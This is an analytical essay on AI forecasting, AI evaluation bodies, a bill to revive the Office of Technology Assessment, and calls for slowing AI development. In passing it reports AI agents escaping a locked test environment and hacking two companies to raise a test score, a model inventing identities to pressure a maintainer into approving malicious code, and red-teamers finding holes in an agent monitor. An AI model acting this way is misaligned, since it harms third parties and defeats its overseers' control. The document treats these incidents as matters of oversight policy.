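Suppose that AI software takes twelve months to double in efficiency, and that every doubling also doubles the research effort, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third 6.75. The times keep shrinking at this rate and add up to 48 months, so the model produces an infinite number of doublings within four years, which means it must become unrealistic before then. If each doubling needs two and a half times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third nearly 19. Progress therefore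 speeds up or slows down depending on whether each doubling needs less or more than twice the work of the one before.

That number is hard to measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some new training methods help little in small experiments and a lot in large ones, so anyone who measures the benefit only at large scale will overestimate how fast the software is improving. Davidson thinks this weakens the case for runaway progress only slightly, but that conclusion depends on a guess about how often AI companies take their measurements.

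The best-known model comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The model used METR's curve to predict when AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the weaknesses of this approach "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It isn't clear what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreements about the shape of the curve lead to vastly different dates.

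*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much AI forecasts depend on personal judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed the AI would need a time horizon of three years, but cut this to one year after a new model impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

In August 2026 the group's most aggressive forecast put the probability that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7 times by November at less than 4 per cent. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with about 80 per cent of the increase due to AI, which the group converted to a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Because the forecasters published a probability, anyone can see that their model did badly, which was never possible with World3.

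They responded by keeping only the runs of the model that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers is February 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also tried simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They all now expect such an AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They listed possible reasons for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. As with the recalibrated World3 of 2023, fitting a model to recent data doesn't repair its structure. The new dates also depend heavily on a single estimate, and METR thinks the true value could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In February 2026 a METR researcher had used a simpler model, with only eight parameters, and got a date of about 2032 for automating 99 per cent of AI research.

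### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a fictional company's AI takes over its coding early in 2027 and leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by the end of that year. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had written an earlier scenario in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that, four years later, the earlier scenario reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That is impressive, although people remember the old scenarios that came true and forget the rest.

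*AI 2027* contains many more checkable numbers than Kahn's scenarios did, and two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 per cent and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

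The details varied in accuracy. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, against a forecast of 85, and the scenario overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the three to nine months forecast. Progress on coding time horizons ran at 66 per cent of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error, or 104 per cent of the pace in a corrected version. The authors deserve credit for being open about the error, since they were grading their own work.

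By November, AI's estimated effect on the speed of research was five months *ahead* of the scenario, so a scenario's grade applies only to the date it was given.

Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as the group's prediction, and in January 2026 the group published a post to correct such misunderstandings. The scenario was set close to the single most likely year (the mode), which can be much earlier than the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened (the median). Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 12 to 2029, 10 to 2030, and smaller amounts to every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance doesn't pass one half until 2030. Kahn and Wiener had issued a similar disclaimer, and such a disclaimer is easy to overlook in a story with a year in its title.

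### AI as a normal technology

The most influential argument against forecasts like these is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between improving a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. A company can release a better model in weeks, but a hospital that wants to use it has to change its routines, training and rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around them.

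On this view, even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would be little help in predicting its effects. Events so far support this. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison underestimated AI's abilities, but they were right that it would have no large effect on national income or employment by late 2026. RAND's 1964 automation panel made the opposite mistake, assuming that capable machines would soon cause mass unemployment.

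Two years is a short test of a claim about decades, though, and AI has spread faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4 per cent. The rise that Anthropic announced in the Remote Labor Index also weakens the argument that AI does well only on artificial tests, because the index uses work that somebody had paid for. But Claude Fable 5.2 did worse than the professional on more than half of the projects.

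The disagreement is sharpest over AI research itself. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new building to use its own model, so Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for delay apply least there. If METR is right that AI has sharply accelerated progress at Anthropic, AI may keep improving quickly even while hospitals and schools adopt it slowly. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review it was no surprise that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. If models keep falling short on such tasks, AI will speed up its own development less than the AI Futures Project expects.

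Forecasters have made much less progress on social effects. In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's impact on human society by 2040, and it later repeated the question, as described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeating a question shows how opinion changes, which a single survey can't. But the panellists are still giving their general impressions, as RAND's panels did.

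## Who assesses advanced AI today, and how do these bodies compare with the OTA?

No single body does the OTA's job for advanced AI. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models, two international panels summarise the research, the GAO advises Congress, and non-profit evaluators such as METR study AI companies from the inside. Some work far faster than the OTA did and test the technology themselves. But most see only what AI companies agree to show them, and only the European Union's AI Office can make a company act on its findings.

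### The main bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science ministry, began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 systems in about two years. Unlike the OTA, which the law barred from running laboratories, the institute spends much of its time on experiments.

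Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The commerce secretary presented this as proof of American dominance. The finding may well be right, but foreigners have reason to be wary of it because the center is also charged with protecting American companies.

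The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The office can demand documents and test the models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly sales, and it can also order a model off the European market. It is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

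Two other bodies review published research. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a summit that Britain held in 2023. Like most OTA reports, it makes no recommendations. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and report once a year. The United States voted against the list of members.

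The GAO remains the body closest to the OTA in form. In April 2025 it published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. It had trouble determining how much energy and water the technology uses because companies generally don't report the details, and its policy options included keeping the status quo.

METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to its website, it also works with the British institute and gives the EU AI Office technical help. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. The OTA's 1995 budget was $21.3 million, or about $45 million in today's money, but METR's donors may spread their commitments over several years.

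| Body | Client and funder | Who chooses the questions | Evidence | Usual speed | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA (1972–95) | Congress | Committee chairmen, the board, the director | Existing research and outside experts; power to subpoena | About two years | No |
| AI Security Institute | British government | Ministers and the institute | Its own tests of models | Weeks to months | No |
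| CAISI | US Commerce Department | The administration | Its own tests of models | Weeks to months | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | The office, within the AI Act | Can demand documents and test models | Too new to say | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments, mainly Britain | Its chair and writers | Published research | Yearly, with shorter updates | No |
| UN scientific panel | UN member states | The panel | Published research | Yearly | No |
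| GAO | Congress | Mostly committees | Existing research, interviews, federal records | Often a year or more | No |
| METR | The public; donors pay | METR, within limits that companies set | Its own tests and company data | Weeks to months | No |

Only the GAO takes its questions from a legislature. Members of Congress can't commission a study from METR or the British institute, although they can call staff from either as witnesses. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face. Witnesses can tell a committee what an evaluator already knows, but the OTA would start new work to answer a committee's questions.

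The newer bodies also lack the OTA's main safeguard of neutrality, a board divided equally between two parties. The British institute and CAISI answer to members of the governing party. The UN spreads the seats on its panel across the world's regions. METR, which has no official standing, relies on taking no payment from the companies it assesses and on publishing its methods.

### A hard test beaten in five hours

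Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could find their own way into a well-protected system. The designers planned the defences around likely attacks, had the security design reviewed, and did not plant a way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results for three OpenAI models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to carry out cyberattacks.

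GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three, broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". The institute found that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never got through.

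Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of what the model can do on this one network. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would succeed in all twelve attempts only about 5 per cent of the time, so the real rate is probably higher. The result is weaker evidence about real companies, because the simulation had no security team watching for intruders and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The test also did not measure what the public can do with the version OpenAI sells, which has its safeguards on.

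The institute published within weeks of OpenAI launching GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It says that no model had beaten its small, weakly defended test network until April 2026. The OTA usually took two years to complete a study. If Congress had asked an office working at that pace to study AI hacking in April 2026, it would have received the report in the spring of 2028.

The institute could work so fast partly because it asked only whether a model could do something, as the OTA had asked of the polygraph, and left others to decide how to respond. The first official response was advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An OTA report would have listed options for legislators, such as making companies patch their software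 faster or restricting who can use the strongest models, though judging by the OTA staff's own review it might not have analysed them very well.

Testing dangerous models also brings a hazard that the OTA never faced. The AI Security Institute has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber test, and in October it described security changes to its testing. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during one of the institute's tests to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an obvious target for attackers. In 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from METR, and later that year somebody systematically probed its public systems.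 METR believes they saw nothing sensitive.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's terms with Anthropic changed during 2026. For a review of how Anthropic assessed the danger of its models acting against people's wishes, METR's staff could use only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or cut any part of the review. It cut nothing, and METR's only changes after the company's comments were to wording, clarity and a point of method, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

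Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement in October, under which a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company. It named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture, a consulting firm, also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate clients, which makes it a strange choice given the standard of independence Anthropic had just set out.

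METR worked on the November assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The work took roughly half a year of one person's time, whereas an OTA study occupied two to six staff for about two years.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it added other developers' models to the same benchmark. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most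 important parts of training without people.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

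Because of the redactions, outsiders can't judge how strong METR's case is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from them that METR has a stronger argument than it could publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That may be true, since METR called the redacted material the most informative it had. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain.

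Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic has proposed this division as one measure outsiders could use to follow the pace of AI development. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all this, and also that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

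METR nevertheless rejected the argument of Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic still invited METR back, on better terms. The risk of losing access doesn't seem to have silenced METR so far, although outsiders can't see what it chose not to write.

### What a subpoena would change

If METR had been backed by the subpoena power of the OTA's board, it would not have had to drop the computing check. If Anthropic had refused to hand over the records, the board could have ordered it to, and the possibility of an order would have given Anthropic a reason to agree to METR's request.

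The OTA also had to leave things out of its public reports. The Pentagon kept parts of the OTA's 1988 study of missile defence from the public, but members of Congress could read the classified version. In METR's case, the company under assessment decided what to remove, and no public official had a right to read the full text. This seems a worse defect than the redactions themselves. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a good reason to keep them from the public but not from a legislator bound to secrecy.

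Compelling disclosure also has drawbacks. Anthropic's staff spoke to METR voluntarily, and METR called its access unprecedented. People who expect a subpoena write less down and speak through lawyers. A company under threat might hand over only the documents listed, without the explanation needed to understand them. The best arrangement is probably voluntary access backed by legal power, which is roughly what the OTA had with federal departments.

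Congressional committees can already subpoena the documents without a new law, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that they send a subpoena to Anthropic. But the committees lack enough staff who could tell whether a bottleneck in a company's training data was real. The OTA's 1972 statute, which includes subpoena power, is also still in force. Congress could use it by appointing a board and an advisory council and approving funding.

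### The bill to bring back the OTA

On 29 October 2026, five members of the House introduced H.R. 10946, which would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, is the lead sponsor. The others are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Democrats Sean Casten and Bill Foster of Illinois and Don Beyer of Virginia.

Their reasons would have been familiar in 1963. In Rep. Don Beyer's press release *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Takano complains that Congress is "flying blind into the future". Casten feels able to judge energy technology but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. He asks how many revolutionary technologies Congress has failed to fund in favour of dead ends. Obernolte wants laws that deal with complex problems without needlessly holding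 back innovation.

*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill would require the office to answer questions within two weeks. The office would also report on scientific and technical trends of national importance, and would coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups could staff it for up to a year each. The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million, the amount the House voted for the OTA in 2019 but the final law left out.

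Answering questions within two weeks addresses the complaint that the OTA was too slow, but it would quickly use up a small budget. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $6 million pays for 24 people. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question a year, about ten would arrive every week and about 20 would be open at any time. If each question kept one person busy for the full two weeks, only four people would be left for other work. The same $6 million would pay the direct costs of about five assessments like the OTA's, which cost about $500,000 each in 1994, or $1.1 million now.

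Short leaves of absence make sense in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly, and they would bring in people Congress could never afford to hire permanently. But a one-year leave is half as long as the average OTA study took. The arrangement could also create conflicts of interest in AI, because many of the best-informed people work for a handful of companies. An engineer on leave from OpenAI would be advising Congress on how to regulate a company they expected to return to. The OTA put industry experts on its panels, where people with other interests could argue with them, and had its own staff write the reports.

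The bill's immediate prospects are poor. Its sponsors introduced it with about two months left in the session, and similar bills in earlier Congresses didn't advance. If it doesn't pass by early January, they will have to start again in the new Congress. A Republican's support and the level of interest in AI make it more promising than previous attempts. But the sponsors would also need the appropriations committees to provide money every year, and the OTA closed because it lost that funding.

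### Is demand the hard part?

Supporters of a new office disagree about what went wrong with the old one. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), by Kate Kohn, describes a shortage of expertise. Lobbyists for AI companies are offering members draft bills, one of which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Kohn cites Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, who thinks Congress has to learn much more before it can legislate meaningfully. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) adds that six of the largest technology companies employ about 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

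Erica Goldman, writing for the same organisation on the same day, also wants a new office, but she thinks the OTA closed for lack of users, so she doubts that expertise alone will keep a new one open. She applies a test from David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice affects decisions when people see it as salient, credible and legitimate. *Salient* advice bears on a decision somebody has to make and arrives when they have to make it. *Credible* advice rests on sound evidence. *Legitimate* advice comes from a process that treats the people affected, and their differing values, fairly. Goldman thinks the OTA earned credibility and legitimacy over most of a decade but never salience.

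"Never" is too strong. The polygraph study took no more than nine months to reach a committee that had asked for it, and the missile defence reports were salient enough to make enemies. But the OTA was salient to almost nobody except committee chairmen. The test also has a weakness, because all three qualities are matters of perception. Anyone explaining a failure afterwards can usually find that one of them was missing, so a closure can't easily prove the test wrong.

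It is still useful for spotting trade-offs. Cash, Clark and colleagues found that most efforts to improve one quality weakened the others. The two-week rule would make a new office more salient, but two weeks is too short for the advisory panel and hundred outside reviewers that gave the OTA its legitimacy. Ashton Carter's 1984 missile defence paper showed the risk of skipping those steps on a divisive subject. A new office could reduce the problem by answering quick questions only from research that others had already reviewed, and by reserving a few slow studies for questions on which the evidence was disputed. However, the Congressional Research Service already does much of the quick work, and duplication was the official reason opponents gave for closing the OTA in 1995.

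The companies' lobbyists are highly salient in this sense because they arrive with a text that a member can introduce next week. Expertise unconnected to a bill will struggle to compete with that, however good it is. Kohn is therefore right about the danger, and Goldman is right that hiring experts won't remove it. An office that compared the competing draft bills clause by clause before a committee voted would be more likely to be used than one that wrote general introductions to AI.

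Today's assessors differ in salience, credibility and legitimacy. The UN panel has the best claim to legitimacy, but a yearly report is slow when AI systems can beat the hardest tests within months. The British institute's hacking result was salient, as the cyber security centre's response shows, and credible because the institute ran the test itself. METR has credibility with specialists but less legitimacy, because no voter or parliament chose it, donors fund it, and its staff share a small job market with the people they assess.

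### Weaknesses that recur

The OTA was established by law and still closed when the majority in Congress changed. CAISI and the British institute had less protection because neither was created by a law. An incoming administration gave CAISI a new name and mission within months. In February 2025 a British minister replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" and announced that it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Both bodies kept working, and some of the changes may have been sensible. But the changes show how quickly one government can redefine an assessor's purpose.

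Losing one assessment body would do less damage now than in 1995, when no other body was ready to take over the OTA's work. If Britain closed its institute, METR, CAISI and the EU AI Office would continue. These bodies are not fully independent of one another, however, because METR helps both the British institute and the AI Office, and nearly all of them need the cooperation of the same few companies. If those companies decided to share less, the work of every body without legal powers would suffer at once.

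The OTA had too few committed users, and some of today's assessors may have a related problem because their most regular users are the organisations they assess. AI companies probably have more practical use for METR than any legislature does, since its reviews help to show the public that a company's risk reports have faced outside criticism. In return, the companies give it access. METR has handled this honestly, but a body in this position has less protection than one that a parliament would want to keep. The EU AI Office is better placed because companies have to deal with it.

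The most persistent weakness is that findings don't require a response. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each lent a staff member to spend three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, and no rule requires OpenAI to let it do so. The British institute's hacking result supported the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI had already given its models, but OpenAI mostly decides what follows from that rating.

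For decades, American transport law has used a middle course between advice that anyone can ignore and a power to ban. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order changes. When it makes a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, however, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would leave the decision with the company or the regulator. Unlike the OTA, evaluators would have a dated record of any refusal, which a journalist, a court or an opposing candidate could use later.

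## Do warnings about AI repeat the Club of Rome's political strategy?

Warnings about AI repeat the Club of Rome's strategy only in part. Like the Club, the people warning about AI have relied on open letters, essays and famous names to persuade governments to act. But many of them build the technology they are warning about, they ask for specific rules instead of a change of values, and voters were uneasy about AI before the latest warnings. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response, although the November elections made such a law more likely.

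### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Elon Musk, one of the first to sign, announced an AI company of his own that July.

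In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy to do because it required no action from them.

The next big letter followed an accident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training its models.

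A week later more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, and did not yet ask for the slowdown itself. Such tools might include a way for one company or country to check what another is training, since nobody will slow down if they suspect their rivals of cheating. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company but expected the need to arise only "at some point in the future".

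In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing AI development now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries agree on limits, and that those countries then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive people and break into computers, so researchers could use the extra time to study dangerous behavior.

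In his second essay, in November, he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and set out what a law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI can build better AI and how fast the whole industry advances.

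The speed limit could be the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for everybody between a much stronger model and its successor. Researchers could presumably keep working with the older model in the meantime. Like the argument about delay in *The Limits to Growth*, the proposal assumes that faults show up late. Anthropic has already adopted its own wait, but of only 14 days. It also postponed training its next model from November to January.

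On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each further step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports both statements.

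### Who is warning whom

| Warning | Who made it | Whom they addressed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | A university team working for a private club | The world's governments and public | An end to growth in population and industrial capital |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Mostly researchers and business people | AI companies, then governments | No training beyond GPT-4 for six months |
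| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Researchers, public figures and company heads | Everyone | A "global priority" |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | The US government | Support for developing ways to slow down |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | The head of one company | Congress | A law in five parts |

The Club of Rome took much of its authority from a computer model. The employees who signed in July had worked on systems that outsiders can't examine, which is a better reason to listen to them than a model. It is also a reason to be suspicious, because they could stop building those systems and mostly haven't. A Salon article (2024) accuses the people most worried about AI of having done more to speed it up than the enthusiasts, by popularising the idea and then going to work for the leading companies. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates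 the whole field, but argues that it also pushes its rivals towards safer practices, because they compete for the same recruits and customers.

The demands in the AI warnings are easier to act on than the Club's call for new values. Congress can write a 60-day wait into a bill, and an inspector can check whether a company waited. The burden also falls on a handful of companies, whereas an end to growth would have affected everybody. But the request in *Pacing the Frontier* is so modest that a government could grant it in full without slowing AI development.

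Other campaigns have sought support outside the companies. In March, churches, parents' groups and unions, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Club had no unions or congregations behind it. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition for a global slowdown led by makers of online videos, claims that they have more than 300 million subscribers combined. But subscribing to a science channel doesn't mean supporting a treaty, and many people must subscribe to several of these channels.

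### Do the warnings serve the companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argued that testing and auditing are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't. If these duties cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million would have to close.

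Sacks is right if the law covers both companies, but Amodei's proposals concern frontier developers. California has already drawn such a line in its 2025 law, SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and take in more than $500 million a year. But such a line leaves small models alone, and safety advocates worry about those too, especially models that people can download and alter.

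The proposed wait also seems a poor way to protect a leader. The company with the strongest model gains most from using it in research, so it would lose most by waiting. Other parts of Amodei's programme suit Anthropic better. To keep China from catching up, he wants strict controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The crackdown would also protect Anthropic's products from cheaper imitations, whatever his motives.

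A second group of critics shares the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that bank supervisors get results because the government can punish the bank. The November essay partly answers this objection, since Amodei now wants the arrangement written into law and thinks nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

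Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that an earlier warning from Anthropic came days after the company filed for a share listing, and that sceptics took it for business strategy. The timing doesn't prove much, because a company about to sell shares has reasons not to frighten investors. A Chinese commentary on the July letter, Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), sensibly allows both that regulation would help the biggest companies keep their position and that their employees had seen AI's abilities grow faster than anyone could check them.

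### Present harms and poorer countries

Many critics think talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as making fraud easier and repeating old prejudices in decisions about jobs or loans. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little to support them. If such claims were leading legislators to neglect present harms, that would be a serious problem.

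The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi looked for this effect in 2025, in three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which worried them more with or without the headlines. Legislators have limited time, however, so a bill on catastrophic risks could still crowd out one on present harms. Dividing the work between the federal government and the states is part of the answer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would override state laws on the safety matters it covers and leave subjects such as child safety and consumer protection to the states.

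In the 1970s, poorer countries objected that zero growth would keep them poor. Slower progress in AI wouldn't have the same effect. A country using models a year or two behind the best could keep catching up, and the gap would narrow if the leaders slowed down. But any medicines that AI helps to discover would arrive later, and many of the people who need them most live in poor countries.

Those countries would also have little say. The July signatories addressed only the American government, and Amodei's plan begins with the democracies. China's leaders see this as an opportunity. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

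Models that poorer countries can download and adapt, without paying an American company for every use, probably matter more to them than how fast the most advanced models improve. Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending downloadable models in the summer of 2026, but Willison (2026) quotes its statement that it has "never advocated for a ban" on them. A pacing law that restricted these models would give poorer countries a much better reason to object.

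### Comparisons with *The Limits to Growth*

People on both sides of the AI debate have looked back to the 1970s. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who has sued AI companies, thinks critics of AI "doomers" overlook a serious tradition of such warnings, in which he includes the Club's 1972 report. In *The collapse of complex societies*, he distinguishes people who announce an apocalypse from those who argue that it follows from particular human decisions and habits. The Club of Rome also connects its report to AI. In *All We Need Is Futures Resilience*, a post on the Club's blog, Heinonen (2023) revisits the report and singles out climate change and AI among existential risks.

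Opponents use the same history to discredit warnings about AI. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* likens them to the panic about population. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* complains that climate campaigners set deadlines and that "the dates passed, but the demands did not recede". Some dated climate predictions did fail, but the warming continued, so a missed date is a poor guide to whether the danger was real.

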